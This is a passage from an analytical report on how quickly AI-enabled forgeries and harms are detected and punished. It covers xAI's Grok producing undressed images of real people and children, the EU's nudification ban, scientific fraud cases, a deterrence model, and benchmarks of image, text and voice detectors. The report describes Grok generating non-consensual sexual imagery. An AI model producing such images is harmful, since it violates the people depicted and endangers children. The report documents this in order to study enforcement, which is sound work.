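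The number also rests on a small count. The Center used an AI tool to sort the sample and then checked by hand the sexualised images that seemed to show children. It found 101. Scaling up from 20,000 images to 4.6 million gives

101 × (4,600,000 / 20,000) ≈ 23,000.

A count of 101 has a sampling error of about √101, or 10, so the 95% range is roughly 81 to 121 images in the sample and 19,000 to 28,000 in total. "At least 23,000" is therefore too definite, though the Center probably missed some older teenagers because it counted only people who looked clearly under 18.

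A bigger uncertainty is how many of the 3 million images show a real person who objected, and nobody has published a reliable count of the victims. The Center looked at the pictures but not the requests behind them, so its total also includes invented people and photos that were already revealing.

On 15 January, the day after X announced its restrictions, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still publicly available on X.

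### Where the investigations stood in early December

Ofcom and the Commission both opened cases within five weeks of the trend's start, but neither had reached a decision by early December.

Ofcom's legal powers had a large gap. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through a search. The Act covers an illegal image that Grok posts on X, but its rules on illegal content don't apply if somebody makes the same image privately in the standalone Grok app and the app doesn't search the web to make it. Ofcom could only consider whether xAI should have checked users' ages before showing them pornography. The gap doesn't limit the ICO's case, because that case covers the processing of personal data in developing and running Grok.

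In February and March Ofcom's staff tested X and Grok from their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the inquiry found that, in certain circumstances, accounts that had not proved their age could see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. On 14 October Ofcom dropped the child-protection part of the case, without deciding whether X had broken the law, to concentrate on illegal content.

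Almost eleven months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, the step before a final decision. It had said in February that such investigations typically take months.

Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, also treats the Commission's case as undecided. The Commission fined Temu 19 months after opening its case, and took almost two years to fine X the first time. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come between August 2027 and January 2028.

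The American cases are also unresolved. Several people are suing xAI over images of themselves, and Techdirt reports that police have arrested a number of Grok users for making abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. In July xAI sued one of its users over such images.

The table counts days from 21 January 2024 for the robocall and from 25 December 2025 for Grok, when the researchers' samples begin:

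| Step | Biden robocall | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator or prosecutor opens a case | 1 day | 18 days (Ofcom), 32 (Commission), 40 (ICO) |
| The company restricts its product or the user | 5 days | 15 days (non-subscribers), 20 (everyone on X) |
| A government blocks the product | – | 16 days (Indonesia) |
| First fine or settlement | 213 days (Lingo), 249 (Kramer) | None from Ofcom or the Commission after 343 days |

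X changed the product quickly, while the penalties were still far off, which suggests that it responded to publicity, national blocks and the threat of a fine. These pressures depend on attention. When 404 Media described the same behaviour in May 2025, far fewer people noticed, and X's general restriction came eight months later.

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest because they could block Grok first and negotiate afterwards. But a block also stops people from using Grok for harmless purposes, and a government could just as easily block a chatbot that criticises it. Ofcom would have to persuade a court before blocking anything, and it must let X respond to its evidence before imposing a fine. These safeguards explain some of Ofcom's delay, but probably not all of it.

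### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The Grok affair changed the law in Europe. In March 2026 members of the European Parliament proposed a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). They added it to the European Commission's existing bill to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Parliament and national governments reached a deal on 7 May (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). The regulation appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July (ComplexDiscovery), and the ban began to apply on 2 December.

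The ban took less than nine months from proposal to application, whereas the Digital Services Act took more than two and a half years. The ban was a short addition to a bill already in progress, and few politicians wanted to defend nudification apps. But DeepNude had appeared in 2019, almost seven years before the EU started work on a ban.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text of the ban. Companies may not sell or offer an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". They also may not offer one that makes child sexual abuse material.

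Almost any image generator could produce such material if someone tried hard enough, so the ban applies to a provider only if its system is intended to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The second condition was presumably written with chatbots like Grok in mind. A user breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such images.

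If someone uploads a holiday photo to a general image editor and gets a nude back on the first try, that is good evidence that the second condition applies. If the user first had to download the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, the original developer would probably not be liable. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that whoever modifies a model in this way becomes responsible for the resulting system. This protects developers of open models, but regulators then have to find each person who modifies one.

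The wording may leave out many of the pictures that caused the scandal, because it covers "intimate parts" and a large share of Grok's images showed women in bikinis. The American Act has a similar limit, since its definition of an intimate image generally requires nudity or sexual conduct. The Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines that could clarify which images the ban covers.

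Fines for large companies can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, which probably include many nudification sites, the limit is whichever is lower. A site with a turnover of €2 million a year would face at most €140,000. The low limit matters less if authorities can also force such a site offline.

### The first day

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Most seemed to rely on users ticking a box to confirm they had consent.

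Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist, to avoid undressing anybody real. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude for free.

This doesn't quite prove that the sites break the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the test picture was invented. A site could in theory recognise real people and refuse to undress them, though nothing suggests that these do. Mantzarlis proposes that regulators inspect how the sites process photos, or set up legal tests with pictures donated by volunteers.

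Companies had known the date since July, though a first-day check is a harsh test of any law. Enforcement falls mainly to national authorities that are new or missing. Germany's network regulator has received more than 40 new posts for its work on AI, Köver reports. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, set up its AI office only five months before the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Die Grünen's *Schilling/Grüne* (2026) criticized Austria for not having named an authority. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament and herself a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

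### New rules or enforcement of old ones?

Vergnolle, who studied X's duties under the Digital Services Act, doubts that Europe needed another ban. X has published three of the annual risk reports the Act requires, and none mentions Grok as a risk. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that the reports should have covered Grok, because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. In her view, if the Commission can't enforce the Act over images of children, it has little hope of enforcing it over disinformation or addictive design.

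She is right about X. X already had legal duties, and the Commission opened its case under the existing law ten months before the new ban began to apply. A company that left its chatbot out of three risk reports might also ignore a new rule unless it first faces a penalty for breaking the old one.

Her argument works less well for the nudification sites. Shultz, an analyst who also worked on the test of the ten sites, explains why with Heumann and other colleagues in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026). The Act's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, but most sexual deepfakes are on small sites, often based outside the EU. Victims usually have to find the images and report them, and EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal. The United States and Britain now require removal within 48 hours. In September Ofcom (2026) told platforms they had weeks left to introduce measures against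 the spread of such images.

Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They connected 46 women, or one in six of the female members, and four men with sexual deepfakes. Only eight of these 50 members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online, or about 3% of the female members. Another 22 had pages that displayed their portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool. For most of the others, the evidence was a leftover search result or a page that may never have contained an image. Removing finished images does not address the pages that put a politician's portrait next to a nudification tool, which invite visitors to make new ones.

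A ban on the tools at least aims to intervene earlier. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, who helped negotiate it, as saying that the apps exist to humiliate and degrade people, overwhelmingly women. Both sides have a point, because the Grok case mostly needs enforcement and the small sites needed a rule that applied to them.

Such a rule can also be too broad. Minnesota passed its own ban on nudification technology in 2026, and xAI sued in July to block it as unconstitutional. Techdirt, a critic of Musk, thinks xAI will probably win because the law is so badly drafted. If it does, the law will protect nobody. The EU's conditions about intended purpose and adequate safeguards make its ban narrower but also give companies more to argue about.

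The companies that supply the sites may be easier to reach than the people who run them. Mantzarlis found that the sites still depended on mainstream businesses such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta was running advertisements for the platform behind one of the sites. The Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the tools from spreading. Shultz and colleagues would go further and require app stores, payment companies and web hosts to check whom they serve.

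Only one of the ten sites appeared to have gone offline by the first day, and it was governed by Estonian law. An operator inside the EU can expect a regulator to contact it, but one outside the EU may face no action unless its payment processor or web host cuts it off.

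## Why some cases took days and others decades, and whether the pattern holds for generative AI

A judge fined the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* within four months of their citing invented cases, but *Nature* took more than eighteen years to retract the Alzheimer's paper with manipulated images. The table lists nine cases roughly in order of the time from first appearance to first penalty, with the unfinished case last.

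| Case | Detection lag | Sanction lag | Penalty | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgisphere study in *The Lancet* | 6 days | 7 days | Retraction | 1,872 citations, many without a warning |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | 14 days | 99 days | $5,000 fine | Fake case names now appear in a genuine ruling |
| MIT materials study | Weeks to 6 months | Up to 6 months | Author no longer at MIT | Two official publications had already cited it |
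| Undressed photographs on Grok | Unclear | 8 months to a national block | Temporary blocks, no fine from Ofcom or the European Commission | Some images stayed public after X restricted Grok |
| Hindawi's paper mill articles | About 1 year | 1–2 years for the first papers | Over 11,300 retractions, journals delisted | Most suspected mill papers across all publishers still stand |
| Demand Media's content farm | About 3 years | 14 months | Lower rank in Google's results | The company declined over several years |
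| Alzheimer's paper in *Nature* | 16 years 4 months | 23 months | Retraction | Nearly 2,500 citations |
| Facebook and Instagram's effect on teenagers | 7 years | 15 years | $375 million verdict, then a settlement of up to $18 billion | First new limits due in late December 2026 |
| Invented references in medical papers | Up to 3 years | Still running for most papers | Correction or retraction for under 2% | Google Scholar lists some of the invented works |

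Some entries depend on when the count starts. The fifteen years for Facebook and Instagram become four and a half if counted from the leak of Facebook's own research.

Problems that take a long time to detect don't necessarily take a long time to sanction. The Alzheimer's paper went unchallenged for sixteen years, but *Nature* then retracted it within two years. Doctors warned about social media fairly early, but the penalties took far longer. An explanation for the delay at one stage may therefore not apply to the other.

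### Five explanations

The cases differ in how easily someone could check the fault, and in whether an opponent or victim had both a reason to complain and the standing to demand an answer. They also differ in whether one gatekeeper (a person or organisation able to remove the content or punish its maker) could act alone, whether the gatekeeper made money from the content, and whether a law or rule already applied.

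| Case | Cheap to check | Complainant with standing | Gatekeeper can act alone | Rule already applied | Gatekeeper profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgisphere | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Mata* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MIT study | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Grok | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Hindawi | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demand Media | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
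| Alzheimer's paper | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Facebook and Instagram | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Invented references | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The difficulty of checking explains some of the differences in detection time, such as that between the AI-generated rat, whose faults anyone could see, and the Alzheimer's paper. It doesn't explain the case of invented references well. They are easy to expose, yet publishers had done nothing about 98% of the affected medical papers by February 2026.

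Comparing those papers with *Mata* is the closest thing here to a controlled experiment, because a chatbot invented the citations both times and they were about equally easy to look up. But Avianca was paying lawyers to look, and a judge had to rule on their objection. A journal's readers gain little by checking its references, and an editor can leave their emails unanswered for years.

In all four cases without a complainant of this kind, the fault went uncorrected for years. But having one isn't enough. Families who blamed Instagram for a teenager's depression had strong reason to sue, but Section 230 was an obstacle. Surgisphere departs slightly from the pattern, because the critics who wrote the open letter had no standing. The retraction came quickly because three of the study's own authors asked for it.

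In nearly every case one gatekeeper could have acted alone, so that power can't explain why some waited. It matters more once a gatekeeper has decided. Google and the Indonesian government could then act at once, whereas Ofcom has to hear X's side first.

Using an existing law saves years compared with writing a new one, which is why the fine for the Biden robocall came much sooner than the first fine under the Digital Services Act. But existing laws aren't always enforced quickly. X already had duties under that Act when Grok began generating fake images of people undressed, and the Commission still hasn't reached a decision. A law isn't always necessary either, since Google demoted content farms without one.

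The gatekeeper's income separates the cases better. Of the four gatekeepers with little money at stake, three acted within seven months of the content's first appearance. The exception, the Alzheimer's paper, fits the pattern worst of all the cases in the table. *Nature* could act alone, had rules on retraction and had no obvious financial reason to protect the paper, but for sixteen years nobody publicly showed that the images were faulty. Gatekeepers that profit from bad content may also remove it eventually. Wiley accepted a large loss at Hindawi, presumably because keeping the papers threatened the rest of its business.

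The presence of a complainant and the gatekeeper's income at stake together fit all nine cases. The three that ended within seven months had at least a partial complainant and a gatekeeper with little income to lose, and each of the others lacked one or both. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because five explanations give ten pairs to try, and anyone filling in such a table already knows how the cases ended. Publicity, which the table leaves out, would probably fit about as well, since X restricted Grok only after its behaviour had become a scandal.

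### The argument from Photoshop

People who aren't worried about generative AI often say that Photoshop caused the same fears. PetaPixel's *AI Empowers Fake Photos and Disinformation in Ways Photoshop Never Could* rejects two versions of this argument. The first is that people expected digital editing to destroy trust in photographs, but society didn't collapse. The second is that fake photos are nothing new, so AI adds little.

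Digital photo editing raised fears similar to those about generative AI. Barrie (2025), in *What the Photoshop Panic Should Have Taught Us About AI*, recalls that *National Geographic* used new software in 1982 to move two pyramids closer together on its cover, and that a 1994 article in *Science* warned of digital image fraud "without a trace". In 2004 a composite photograph put the presidential candidate John Kerry on a stage beside Jane Fonda, an actress who had campaigned against the Vietnam War. Conservative commentators seized on it, and *The New York Times* covered it about a week before it was exposed as a fake.

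Barrie, who teaches photography, suggests that the alarm over Photoshop faded because people tried the software and found that a convincing fake was hard to make, so they expected fakes to stay rare. The experience with Photoshop should carry over to AI if society coped by getting good at catching forgeries, but not if it coped because few people could make a good one, since AI has removed that protection.

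In *Hello, you're here*, The Verge's Jess Weatherbed describes how much work it used to take to fake a photo suggesting that someone had a drug problem. A forger needed desktop software (Photoshop alone costs $264 a year) and pictures of drug equipment with matching light and camera angles, and then had to blend in the edges, colours and shadows. One of Weatherbed's colleagues did it on a Google phone by tapping part of a photo and typing a description of what to add.

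Weatherbed also replies that society never solved the problems Photoshop caused. People may just have got used to the damage. In 2003 the British edition of *GQ* slimmed Kate Winslet on its cover without telling her. France later required magazines to disclose such retouching, but Weatherbed cites a study in which media images harmed women's and girls' body image just as much with a label as without. In biology, the jump in duplicated images in 2003 had also not reversed by 2014.

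The blogger Stephen Downes objects that Weatherbed's argument would reserve photo manipulation for rich and well-educated people, and says nobody should have trusted photographs in the first place. More suspicion might make each fake less persuasive, but it does harm if people can't direct it at the right targets, and there is some evidence that they can't. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) had 1,768 people play an online game judging whether voice recordings were real, and compared the results with a similar game from 2021. Players caught about the same share of fakes (71%, down from 73%) but recognised only 64% of the real recordings, down from 73%. The players were volunteers, so the public may differ.

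The most direct comparison between AI-generated and edited forgeries comes from X, where volunteers write corrections called Community Notes and other users rate them. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) sorted about 66,000 notes on misleading images by type. The median time to a first note was 11.7 hours for AI-generated images and 8.5 hours for edited ones. Raters then agreed on a note for about 30% of the posts in both groups. They agreed more often on notes for AI-generated videos than for edited videos.

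Three extra hours is a modest difference, so this result favors the Photoshop optimists. But AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular posts as among all posts in the dataset, so the delay mattered more for them.

### What a list of caught forgeries leaves out

An AI image that fools everyone never gets a note, so it is missing from the comparison. The nine cases have the same weakness, because each was included only because somebody exposed it. They show how long it took to catch these forgeries, but not what share of all forgeries they represent.

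Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, compares the search for fraud to cancer screening. He told Bradford in *Rising Retraction Rates* that when a country doesn't screen, doctors see only a few late-stage cases and conclude that the disease is rare. Retractions make up less than 1% of the biomedical literature, and Oransky thinks journals need to retract more.

Surveys give some idea of how much fraud goes uncorrected. *Modelling science trustworthiness under publish or perish pressure* (Grimes, Bauch and Ioannidis, 2018) cites figures showing that journals had retracted about 0.02% of the papers in the PubMed index for misconduct, while surveys suggested that about 2% of scientists had committed fraud. Dividing the first figure by the second doesn't give the share of fraud that journals catch, because the first is a percentage of papers and the second is a percentage of scientists,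 and a scientist who faked one result may have written fifty honest papers.

A better method is to check papers whether or not anyone suspects them. The survey of 20,621 papers with western blots and the audits of invented references both did this. Such checks still miss any fault that the checker can't see.

The average lag can even fall while the problem gets worse. Suppose forgers make two kinds of fake. Investigators catch every crude fake after one month, and they catch some of the careful ones after three years. Then AI makes both kinds ten times as common and the careful ones harder to spot:

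| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crude fakes | 100, all caught | 1,000, all caught |
| Careful fakes | 100, of which 50 caught | 1,000, of which 100 caught |
| Average lag of caught fakes | 12.7 months | 4.2 months |
| Share of all fakes caught | 75% | 55% |
| Never caught | 50 | 900 |

Correction appears to have become three times as fast, although investigators take as long as before on each kind of fake. The average time falls because crude fakes now make up most of those caught. Unlike right-censoring, this distortion doesn't go away if we wait a few more years, because the 900 are never detected.

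The AI images that journals retracted quickly, such as the rat, mostly look like the crude kind.

Mark Hanson, an immunologist interviewed by Bradford, is less worried about bad studies that go uncaught, because he thinks scientists move on from them. Jennifer Byrne, who investigates suspect cancer papers, replies that laboratories waste time and money trying to repeat experiments that never took place. Hanson is probably right about papers that nobody uses, but his argument doesn't extend to fake nudes, which continue to harm the people depicted while they remain online.

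### How much detection would make fraud unprofitable

Catching every forgery is impossible, so it would be useful to know how much detection is enough. Grimes and his co-authors built a simple mathematical model to study this question in science.

The model starts by giving diligent scientists 65% of a field's research money, careless ones 33% and unethical ones 2%. In each funding cycle, a group's money grows or shrinks according to how many papers it published in leading journals. These journals have room for 120 papers and give 90% of the space to positive results. Diligent scientists submit 5% of their false positives, and careless ones submit 10%. The unethical group is as careful as the diligent one but also submits invented results. Grimes and colleagues set the rate of invented results so that about 1% of published papers would be fraudulent in a field with many false positives.

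Let *η* be the share of published frauds that somebody detects and punishes. If total funding stays constant, the unethical group's money *z* changes from one cycle to the next like this:

*z*(*t* + 1) = (*L*/*A* − *ηF*) × *z*(*t*)

Here *L* is the number of papers the group publishes per unit of funding, *A* is the average for the whole field, and *F* is the number of frauds the group publishes per unit of funding. Its money shrinks when the bracket is below 1, which requires

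*η* > (*L*/*A* − 1) / *F*.

With the model's default values and 100 units of funding in the field, the unethical group publishes 22.2% more than average for the same money and commits 0.289 frauds per unit of funding. The threshold is 0.222 / 0.289, or about 77%. Journals had retracted only 29% of suspected paper mill articles, and researchers who lose a paper don't always lose money.

The 77% depends heavily on how severe the punishment is. In the formula, each detected fraud costs the group one unit of funding, enough for 1.2 papers. If it cost five units, detecting about 15% of the frauds would be enough. In the model, harsher penalties can therefore make up for poor detection. They also do more damage when the accused is innocent, but the model doesn't include false accusations.

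If AI let the unethical group in the model invent results at twice the rate, the threshold would rise only from 77% to 79%, because the group's penalties would grow along with its gains. But investigators would have to catch 79% of about twice as many frauds.

Other assumptions are more doubtful. The model bases funding only on publications, although citations and awards matter too. Scientists in the model never move between groups, so the threat of punishment never persuades anyone to stop cheating, which probably makes detection look less useful than it is. But catching more fraudsters in the simulations did little to make the literature more reliable, because much of the funding went to careless scientists instead. The literature was most reliable when journals ignored whether a result was positive.

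### Do detectors keep up with generators?

AI can help investigators as well as forgers, and with text it has helped them a great deal. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave general-purpose AI models one document at a time and asked who wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly accused one of 9,687 human ones. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 also caught 97% and accused none. (One of the authors works for Pangram.)

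The models improved without anyone training them as detectors. In a smaller sample, GPT-4o, released in 2024, correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time. Hindawi's 2023 remark that nobody could reliably detect such text is out of date.

AI prose is still difficult to recognise when a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or polished the text. Fable 5.2 recognised it in 81% of such cases. False alarms also rise when a detector's user accepts weaker evidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that the detector GPTZero rarely flagged essays written before ChatGPT existed, but its error rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts.

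Knowing that a chatbot wrote a paper also doesn't show that anything in it is false. Many journals allow authors to use AI for the writing, and a forger can describe invented data in his own words.

AI-generated images are harder to detect. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen published detectors on pictures from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026. Most did about as well as a coin toss, and three caught at most 0.2% of the fakes. The team then trained its own detector on a small part of the collection. It was 88.5% accurate on the rest, but only about 70% and 68% accurate on two other collections.

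*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its detector averaged an AUC of 93.4 out of 100 on 14 generators released after December 2024. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real image, so guessing would give 50. A high AUC means only that the detector ranks images well. A user still has to choose the score above which to flag an image as fake, and a cut-off that works for one generator may fail for the next.

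Detection rates fell over time for AI images that people posted on X. Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialised detectors and three general models on images from 2023 to 2025. The specialised detector RINE caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 and 39% of those from late 2025. Google's Gemma 3, a general model, fell from 82% to 62%. The general models tested were fairly small, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

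People have also got worse at recognising AI-generated images. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that American adults recognise images from early versions of Midjourney 71% of the time, but those from generators released since 2025 only 54% of the time.

The results for scientific images are the most worrying. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT to reverse the apparent result in each of 52 real images of western blots and tumours. When 24 researchers with doctorates saw the real and altered versions, they told the two apart correctly 50.5% of the time. The best of three commercial detectors had an AUC of 79. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (Gosselin, 2025) had already found that one free tool caught 96% of AI-made blots but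 also flagged 46% of real ones. *SciFigDetect* (2026) reports that existing detectors also fail on AI-generated scientific figures unless they are retrained.

Voice detectors give mixed results. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time, far more often than their listeners, but only 84% of the time on fakes from one of the newest types of voice generator. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes a test in which the AUC of leading audio detectors fell by about half, compared with earlier tests, on fakes that had circulated online in 2024.

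The table compares some of these results:

| Material | Who or what judged it | Fakes caught | Real items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written entirely by AI | Gemini 4 Carbon (Desai and colleagues) | 97% | 0.01% |
| Pictures from 26 recent generators | Retrained detector (Ding and colleagues) | 87% | 10% |
| Pictures posted on X | GPT-5-mini (Chrysidis and colleagues) | 55% | 15% |
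| Voice recordings | Human listeners (Müller and Choong) | 71% | 36% |
| Western blots and tumour photos | PhD-level researchers (Luo and colleagues) | 38.5% | 38.5% |

The last column matters most when fakes are rare. Suppose a publisher screens 100,000 items, of which 1% are fake. At the error rates for text, it would get about 980 alarms, 99% of them correct. With Ding's image detector, it would get about 11,000 alarms, only 8% of them correct, so someone would have to investigate more than 10,000 honest authors to find 873 forgers.

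False alarms also affect people outside science. In October 2026 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the tool. A politician could use an error like that to disown a genuine photograph.

Forgers have an advantage because they can try again. Luo's team needed five to ten attempts per image and discarded the failures, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a single attempt succeeds. But a real forger would discard the failures too, and could run the best result through a public detector before submitting it.

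When a forgery stays in the record, investigators have an advantage because publishers can search their archives again with better tools and catch fakes that the tools available at submission missed. The team that checked brain-injury studies found faulty images in papers dating back to 2008. But a better detector next year doesn't help voters who get a fake phone call two days before an election.
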